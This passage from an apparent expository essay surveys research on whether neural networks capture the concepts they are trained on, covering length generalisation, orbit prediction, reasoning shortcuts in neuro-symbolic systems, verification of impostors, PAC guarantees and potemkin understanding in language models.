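A harder test is to give a network inputs longer than any in its training data. If it has learned only patterns that work for short inputs, it should start to fail.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested this with 20,910 networks and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks on strings by the kind of memory they require. Checking whether a string has an even number of 1s requires a fixed amount of memory. Reversing a string requires a stack, from which a machine can read only the most recent item. Duplicating a string requires a tape, on which it can move back and forth. The networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of 41 to 500. The table shows the percentage of correct output symbols for the best training run. Guessing would give 50%. An LSTM is a recurrent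 network with a more elaborate internal memory.

| Task | Recurrent network | Recurrent with stack | Recurrent with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd number of 1s | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Add binary numbers | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
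| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |

The networks with the right kind of memory mostly succeeded. One recurrent network learned to tell even from odd, and its internal states formed four clusters. These matched a correct procedure that tracks the last symbol and whether the count so far is even. This match is stronger evidence of capture than the score, since the procedure works for strings of any length. The transformers did badly on most tasks. Delétang and colleagues suspect this is because transformers mark each position in a string with a numerical code, and longer strings include codes that did not occur in training.

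Because these are the best of ten runs, the low scores show that training usually fails for those combinations of network and task. But Delétang and colleagues point out that suitable weights might exist even where training did not find them. The networks also had to answer without writing intermediate steps, which limits what a transformer can compute. The results are therefore a poor guide to current language models, which write such steps.

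Theorists have since tried to calculate how long the training strings must be. Much of this work uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For instance, a program can check that brackets balance and are never nested more than four deep by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones at each position. The difference must always be between 0 and 4, and must be 0 at the end. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) report that earlier researchers had proved that transformers trained by an idealised procedure eventually generalise to all lengths for exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. This is identification in the limit, as in Gold's theory, so it does not specify how long the training strings must be.

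Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first estimates of how long training strings must be for some simple transformers to generalise to longer ones. They proved that a transformer generalises in this way once its behaviour on the training strings can simulate its behaviour on longer strings.

Yang and colleagues then proved that no general formula for a sufficient length exists once transformers have two or more layers. Their proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs. For example, one can write a program that accepts a string only if the counts of two of its letters, x and y, satisfy x² − 61y² = 1 with y greater than 0. The smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980, so the program rejects every string shorter than about 2 billion letters. A learner that sees only shorter strings cannot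 distinguish this program from one that rejects everything.

No formula can give a sufficient string length for every size of program. If one did, we could tell whether any Diophantine equation has a solution by testing all strings up to that length, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for every equation.

The outlook is a little better for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. Yang and colleagues found a formula for the string length in this case, which grows exponentially with the size of the program. They also proved that some programs require strings that long.

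These theorems concern guarantees for a learner that sees every string up to a given length and fits them all perfectly. Gradient descent can hardly have a better guarantee than such a learner. But the theorems cover the worst case, which involves contrived programs. For simpler programs, such as one that decides whether a string has more a's than b's, much shorter training strings are enough.

In practice, training on the same task can succeed or fail depending on the length of the examples. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which networks with 50 million to 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, networks could handle 60. Beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) similarly conclude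 from theory that longer training strings can be exponentially more efficient than additional ones. If this also holds for sound, a network may learn more from a few long recordings of a ship than from many short clips, but the theory covers only strings of discrete symbols.

### Orbits and forces

A network may also predict its data very well without learning the law that produced them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

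They then trained the network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

m1 · m2 / r²,

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. A network that already used this law to predict orbits should need few examples. In fact, its forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m1)), which does not depend on distance at all. When they gave a simpler learner the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law, so the task itself was not impossible.

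Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Their networks almost always predicted legal moves, which does not require distinguishing between boards that have the same legal moves. When the networks learned new tasks, they tended to treat such boards alike.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure with planets to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring intervals as unrelated. It never learned a precise map of where the intervals lie, and so lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate forces.

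In a simpler simulation, Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many earlier positions it could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less accurately (about 0.9). With two positions, it encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999) but the orbit's dimensions less accurately.

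The result with two positions makes sense, because for a short interval Δt the next position is approximately

2 · (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) · Δt².

Two points are not enough to fit an ellipse, so the network has to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. With 100 points it can fit the ellipse and continue the curve, which gave more accurate predictions. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by gravity.

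Liu and colleagues conclude that simple design choices determine which law a network learns. The evidence is good for this simulation, but they chose two positions because they knew Newton's law needs only two. They also tested for quantities they already had in mind. Finding the force inside a network does not mean the network could state the law or apply it to a new problem.

Neither study shows that the networks failed to capture the concept they were trained on. If the concept is "the path of a single planet around a sun", its range is ellipses with the right timing, and a program that continues ellipses encodes it correctly. Newton's law has a wider range that includes planets pulling on each other, which Vafa's main simulation left out. The ellipse program and Newton's law both fit every training example, so the examples gave no basis for preferring the wider law.

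### The same picture from different workings

Two networks that are right about everything in a concept's range may still differ in how easily they learn something new. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, examined networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

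One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program produced variations on the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues took a network of the same design, started it with random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it drew almost the same skull. Comparing the two unit by unit, they found that the Picbreeder network used the symmetry of the face from an early layer onward, and that changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, separate and tangled calculations produced the two halves of the face, and changing a weight only distorted the picture.

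Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation". By Achille and Soatto's definition, both networks have captured the picture, since their outputs are the same across its range. But the trained network lacks a structure that would help it draw other faces. The difference may come from the order of learning. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were first symmetrical, then looked like a face, and then became a skull. Gradient descent trained the network directly on the final picture, with no intermediate goals like the extra terms in a staircase function.

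The comparison is striking but biased towards Picbreeder. People had chosen this skull from a huge number of less successful pictures, and the trained network had to reproduce one picture instead of learning from many. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to gradient descent with a single fixed goal. They note that the evolutionary program behind Picbreeder also produced bloated networks when it was given a target picture.

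Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong each time with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests it used different procedures for the same arithmetic. The later model GPT-4 got such sums right. The researchers leave open whether GPT-4 had learned a single procedure for addition or still had several that now covered more cases.

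## Can an outsider tell what a learner's symbol stands for?

GPT-4's correct sums did not show whether it had learned one procedure for addition or several. The same problem arises with any learner, including a person, when an observer can only compare answers. Philosophers described this problem decades before language models existed.

### Gavagai and quus

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a local speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it. Every scene that contains one of the three contains the others. Achille and Soatto call such concepts indistinguishable and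 leave them out of their theory.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. They may use "plus" to mean addition, or to mean "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All their past answers fit both meanings, but 68 plus 57 is 125 under the first and 5 under the second. Kripke also argues that no fact about the person's past behaviour or state of mind settles which they meant.

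### Right answers from wrong symbols

The problem can be stated exactly for neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with fixed rules. The network turns a signal into symbols, and the rules calculate an answer from the symbols. Labelling the symbols is expensive, so engineers usually train these systems with labels for only the final answers. The system can then reach correct answers even though the network has tied its symbols to the wrong things, a failure called a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) review the research on these shortcuts in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

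Take a system that receives two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1. The network outputs a symbol for each picture, and the rule computes their XOR, which is 1 if the symbols differ and 0 if they are the same. Three different networks give the right answer every time:

| Pictured bits | Correct network | Network that swaps 0 and 1 | Network that merges cases | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
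| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The second network gets every picture wrong, but no amount of data will reveal the error, because two bits differ exactly when their opposites differ. Renaming its symbols would fix it, but would not fix the third network, which does not distinguish a pair of 0s from a pair of 1s.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, call a system output correct on an input if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if the symbols its network passes to its symbolic rule are right. When the rule itself is right, correct symbols guarantee a correct answer. But a system can also reach a correct answer from wrong symbols. For example, an addition system that reads a 3 and a 5 as two 4s still answers 8. Bembenek and Murray show that for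 some rules, including XOR, an observer who knows only the right answers can never be certain that the symbols are correct, whatever the network, training method or amount of data.

The result assumes that the observer has no information about the symbols, not even how often each should occur. A little information can be enough to detect a swap. If the observer knew that 70% of the pictures show a 0, they could identify the swapped network because it would output 1 for 70% of them. Pickett and colleagues used the order of letters in English in a similar way.

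An outsider can also test the network by changing the rule. Bembenek and Murray point out that a symbol-correct system for adding handwritten digits can subtract them without further training, once someone replaces a + b with a − b. Replacing XOR with AND, which is 1 only if both symbols are 1, would expose the swapped network, because it would answer 1 for two pictures of 0. But the outsider needs access to the symbols that the network passes to the rule.

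A wrong symbol can do harm when someone reuses it for another task. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Its network can confuse the two and still stop correctly every time. If engineers then put the network in an ambulance, which is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, it might mistake a pedestrian for a red light and the ambulance might keep driving.

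### Counting the shortcuts

An outsider can sometimes work out in advance whether correct answers will guarantee correct symbols. Let g be the correct symbols for an input, α(g) the symbols that a network outputs instead, and R the rule. The number of shortcuts is

(number of maps α with R(α(g)) = R(g) for every g in the data) − 1,

where the 1 is the correct map. The formula counts only maps that always turn the same correct symbols into the same output.

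In the XOR example, a network could map each of the four possible pairs of bits to any of the four, which gives 4^4 = 256 maps. To keep the answer right, it has to map each pair to one of the two pairs with the same XOR. That leaves 2^4 = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts. If the same network processes each picture separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1. In the car example, the car may go only when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, and the other three combinations all mean "stop". Each of these three can be mapped to any of the three, which gives 3^3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts.

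The count also depends on which examples the data contain. Suppose a system learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and processes each digit separately. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, since 3 + 6 is also 9 and 1 + 4 is also 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The system must read 5 correctly to get 5 + 5 = 10. The other sums containing 5 then determine 4 and 3, and 3 determines 2.

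If the count is zero, a system that fits the answers perfectly must have the correct symbols. Marconato and colleagues list three conditions for this theorem: the signal must determine the symbols, the symbols must determine the answer, and a system that outputs probabilities must not do better by spreading them over symbols that lead to different answers. The outsider must also know which symbols the task involves. Under these conditions, the outsider can tell from the system's behaviour what its symbols stand for, at least for the inputs in the data.

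A version of the guarantee covers systems that make some mistakes. It applies when a single network processes k separate pictures and the rule gives a different answer for each symbol when that symbol is repeated k times. Addition of two digits meets this condition because 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 differ, but XOR does not because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. Suppose the network misreads 3 as 5 in a share q of all pictures. If the pictures in a pair are independent, it makes this mistake on both in q² of pairs and answers 10 instead of 6. So if 1% of all answers are wrong, q² is at most 0.01, and this mistake affects at most 10% of pictures. An error rate of 0.01% would lower the limit to 1%. The guarantee weakens as k grows, because the mistake must then occur on all k pictures at once.

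### What removes them

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. It prevented all shortcuts in the tests on arithmetic and simple scenes that Marconato and colleagues review, but not in BDD-OIA, a realistic driving task. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of symbols. Another remedy is to give each concept a few labelled examples and compare new signals with them. This takes less labelling and also worked on arithmetic and simple scenes, but it didn't remove every shortcut from the driving task. Two methods that need no extra labels didn't either, and the review lists no remedy that did.

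Training one network on several tasks can help, because its symbols then have to work for all of them. Marconato and colleagues recommend asking for the product of two digits as well as the sum. They wrongly say that this leaves only the correct reading of 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, when swapping 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding an example with two equal digits, such as 5 and 5, would rule out any swap that involves 5.

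Even if some shortcuts remain, engineers can find out which symbols they affect. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for using different symbols. For the car, one network might output "red light" for pedestrians and another the reverse, while all of them agree about green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence in "pedestrian" and "red light" and high confidence in "green light". Five to ten networks are usually enough, and people can then label only the doubtful symbols. Disagreement between runs, which sparse autoencoders also show, is a useful warning here, but agreement is weaker evidence because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

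### Testing without end

Achille and Soatto argue that a finite number of tests cannot settle what a machine has captured. Suppose a machine is given the first digits of π and prints more. An examiner can check each new digit, but however many are right, a later one may be wrong. A machine that divides 355 by 113, for example, prints 3.141592 correctly, and then a 9 where π has a 6. Achille and Soatto conclude that the examiner has to keep testing, which they call continuous validation. The examiner may treat the machine as having captured π only until a test shows otherwise.

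An examiner who can read the machine's program can instead try to prove that it computes π. No general method can decide this for every program, but a mathematician can often prove it for a particular one, and the proof covers all the digits. Achille and Soatto don't consider this option because they assume that outsiders usually cannot access a learner's encoding. Anyone may be able to read a trained ship classifier's weights, but "tug" has no mathematical definition to compare them with. The case for endless testing is therefore much stronger for "tug" than for π.

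### Learners that choose their observations

A learner can make faster progress if it decides what to observe next. Achille and Soatto compare such a learner to a player of twenty questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one object among 2^20, or 1,048,576. A passive learner that listened to the answers to every question in English, in alphabetical order, would eventually get the same information but would take enormously longer.

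A camera can also move to get around obstacles or to record details that were too small to register from farther away. If it holds its view steady, it can average many readings to reduce random noise. With 100 independent readings, the variance of the noise falls to a hundredth. A passive camera may never receive the observations it needs, because the object may stay hidden or too far away.

Achille and Soatto claim that active sensing has no such benefit for sound. They argue that sounds add together, so if a learner plays a sound, the microphone records the ship plus that sound, and subtracting it leaves what a passive microphone would have recorded. This is right if the ship does not affect the learner's sound. But active sonar sends out a pulse and records the echo, which depends on the ship's distance and shape. Their model treats echoes as noise, so it leaves out the main reason for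 making a sound.

Their central result about active learners is also too strong. They consider a possibly infinite list of physical objects, any two of which would differ in some observation, and claim that some finite sequence of actions gives a different record for every object on the list. This is impossible if the list is infinite and the sensor has finitely many possible readings. With m possible readings at each step, there are at most m^t records after t steps, so some objects on an infinite list must still share one, however the learner chooses its actions. For example, a sensor that reports only "light" or "dark" has at most 1,048,576 records after 20 steps, so two of any 1,048,577 objects must share a record.

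The claim does hold for a finite list, because the learner can keep testing until it has separated every pair. Objects with limited mass and size form a finite list under the Bekenstein bound, but recording enough information to specify any object of 1 kg and 1 m radius could take more than 10^28 years at 30 images per second.

In an infinite list, a finite test can still tell any two candidates apart. This is enough for Gold's learner, which only has to rule out the finitely many wrong candidates ahead of the right one. It does not guarantee that the learner will ever have separated the true object from all the others. For example, suppose one lamp never flashes, and the others on an infinite list first flash after 1 second, 2 seconds, 3 seconds and so on. Any two of these lamps will eventually differ, but an observer of the lamp that never flashes will always have infinitely many others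 left to rule out. The claim about capture therefore stands despite the error in the corollary.

### Impostors that keep adapting

In authentication, the learner is a verifier that must reject impostors. Achille and Soatto argue that a verifier that only records will always lag behind the impostor, who can learn to match whatever it has recorded. An active verifier can set challenges, for example by changing the light or asking the person to turn their head. Achille and Soatto claim that an impostor who tries to adapt will fail by some finite time, though nobody can know when that time has passed.

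This works against an impostor who plays a recorded video or needs longer to respond than the verifier allows, but not against every impostor that keeps adapting. By Achille and Soatto's own theory, a finite program can represent all the signals that a person would produce, and a learner, which could be an impostor, can capture that program. An impostor that watches the genuine person meet enough challenges before taking their place may meet every later one. An impostor could also lure the genuine person into another video call, pass each challenge on to them and return their response. Neither impostor is guaranteed to fail by any given time.

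The verifier therefore needs some limit on what the impostor can observe or how fast it can respond. Achille and Soatto rely on such a limit when they say relearning cannot be instantaneous and must cause a delay. A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds between images, and an impostor whose program is faster than that could keep up. Their conclusion that the verifier has to keep testing is safer than their claim that the impostor will eventually fail. A wrong response can expose an impostor if the verifier knows the right one, but no number of right responses proves that someone is genuine. Formal learning theory calls such a claim refutable but not verifiable.

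### Bounded error with high confidence

Statisticians can avoid endless testing by asking for less. The aim in Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework, known as probably approximately correct learning, is a low error rate with high probability, for signals that come from a fixed distribution. If a classifier mislabels at least a share ε of these signals, the probability that it gets n independent ones right is at most

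(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. An examiner who tests a ship classifier on 299 random recordings and finds no mistakes can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. If it makes no mistakes on 6,905 random recordings, the examiner can be 99.9% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The examiner doesn't need to inspect the weights or list the possible concepts.

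The guarantee covers only a share of signals, so the mistakes in the remaining 1% could all fall on one rare type of tug. It also requires independent tests, which 299 clips cut from a few recordings would not provide. Nor does it cover signals that the distribution leaves out, so someone who means quus will pass any number of random tests with numbers below 57.

Achille and Soatto reject the assumption of a fixed distribution. They call it an "article of faith that future data will be drawn from the same" distribution, and say it is groundless because nobody can falsify it. They are right that no finite run of data contradicts it, since an unlikely run is still possible, but an examiner can find strong evidence against it. If the error rate had been 1% and the classifier then made 20 mistakes in 100 recordings, chance would be a very poor explanation. The objection also applies to their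 own theory, because no finite run of data can contradict its assumption that every signal in the range eventually appears.

An examiner can sometimes know that the assumption holds. One who draws 299 recordings at random from an archive of 10,000 knows the distribution, because the examiner created it. The result is a sound guarantee about the archive. It does not extend to next year's ships without a further assumption, and it is no use against an impostor who chooses what the sensor receives. Achille and Soatto's objection is strongest in authentication, the case they care about.

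### Valid examples without the right concept

An outsider might ask a learner to produce new examples of a concept instead of judging given ones. As the multiples of k showed, a learner can pass this test without identifying the concept. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example in which identification is impossible. In a simplified version, one possible language contains all integers, and the others contain all integers from 0 upward, from −1 upward, from −2 upward and so on. The learner sees only numbers that belong to the language.

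Gold's adversary can defeat any learner here. It presents 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upward", then adds −1 and continues until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", and repeats this with lower and lower numbers without end. The learner can still generate valid examples easily, because one more than the largest number so far is always correct, but it never finds out whether there is a lower limit.

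The general proof needs more care because a generator using the first listed language that fits the data could get stuck on one that is too large, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* explains. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the solution. After n observations, the algorithm takes the first n languages and discards any that lack an observed string. It then keeps each language that lies inside all the remaining ones before it on the list. These form a chain, and the algorithm outputs a new string from the last language in it. Eventually the data rule out every earlier language that does not contain the true one, so the true language joins the chain and stays there. Any later language in the chain lies inside the true one, so every string from the last language is valid.

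Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that if the collection is finite, the number of different examples the generator needs can be known in advance. No such number exists for identification. Suppose the language contains either all strings or only those of even length. However many even-length strings the learner receives, the next could have odd length, so the learner cannot be sure which language it is seeing. But it can safely generate even-length strings from the start.

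These generators may produce only a narrow part of the language. In the whole-number example, every output is larger than any number the learner has received. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a generator must give up breadth to guarantee validity. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) and other work found that generating with breadth is harder, and for some definitions of breadth as hard as identification. An outsider therefore learns more from the variety of a learner's examples than from a long run of valid ones, and still more from testing whether the learner rejects things just outside the concept.

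### Detecting false statements

The outsider could also be a program that checks a language model. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, by Amin Karbasi and colleagues, treats the true statements as an unknown language. If the program's only examples are true statements, deciding whether the model can produce anything outside that language is as hard as identifying the language itself.

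The proof builds a detector from a learner that can identify the language, and such a learner from a detector. The detector checks the model's possible outputs against the learner's current guess at the language. The learner uses the detector to test each candidate language as if it were a model's output. If a candidate is too broad, the detector eventually reports that it contains false statements. The learner chooses the first candidate that fits the data and passes this test, and its choice is eventually the true language.

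Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their result with an incorrect example. A learner can identify an unknown number from positive examples of its multiples alone, so by their own theorem a detector exists for this case, although they say none does. A correct example would be the collection containing the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set of integers greater than or equal to it, because no learner can identify every set in that collection from positive examples alone.

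When the detector also receives statements labelled false, a simple method always works. The detector raises an alarm if the model could produce any of those statements. For example, if the true statements are the whole numbers from −5 upward and the model can output any whole number, the label "false" on −6 is enough to trigger an alarm. An alarm is certain to be correct, but the absence of one is not, because the next statement labelled false may be one that the model could produce.

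The definition is too strict for real language models. A softmax gives every next token a probability above zero, so unless engineers exclude unlikely tokens, a model could in principle produce any false statement. A detector that flagged every such model would be correct but useless. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying whether false statements exceed some threshold, which is closer to what users need.

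### Exams designed for people

Teachers can find out what pupils mean by "plus" with a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand a concept. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and nobody misunderstands addition as quus. Examiners can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that only a person who understands the concept will answer correctly.

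A keystone is a test that rules out every wrong interpretation that people might have. It also works for language models if their possible interpretations are the same as people's. But a model may have an interpretation that no person would have, and then it can pass the keystone and fail on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the false fronts of Potemkin villages.

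They tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models first had to define each concept, and they did so correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met given conditions, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. The table shows how often, in percent, the models failed these tasks on concepts they had defined correctly.

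| Model | Judging examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate so that guessing scores 1. Their reported rate of 0.55 for judging examples therefore means that the models were right in almost three quarters of cases, though readers could easily take it to mean that the models were wrong more than half the time.

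The results are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to how these models would use a concept. They are weaker evidence that the models misunderstood concepts in ways that no person would. The second conclusion holds only if people who can define a concept can also apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues assume this, but many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium and still fail to find one. Some of the labels are also debatable, such as those for whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Because the models defined nearly everything correctly, the rates are little more than ordinary error rates on the harder tasks.

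The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the argument about keystones does not depend on those percentages. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a high score on one random sample of exam questions predicts a similar score on another. Such a score predicts success at other tasks only if the model's possible misunderstandings resemble a person's.

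One of their cases is harder to explain as ordinary error. GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyming scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then supplied a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not. The definition of a potemkin assumes that a model has a single interpretation of a concept, which sorts everything into what fits and what does not. Here the model judged the rhyme correctly but failed to produce one, so an outsider who asks which poems its "ABAB" covers may get a different answer depending on whether the model is judging or writing.
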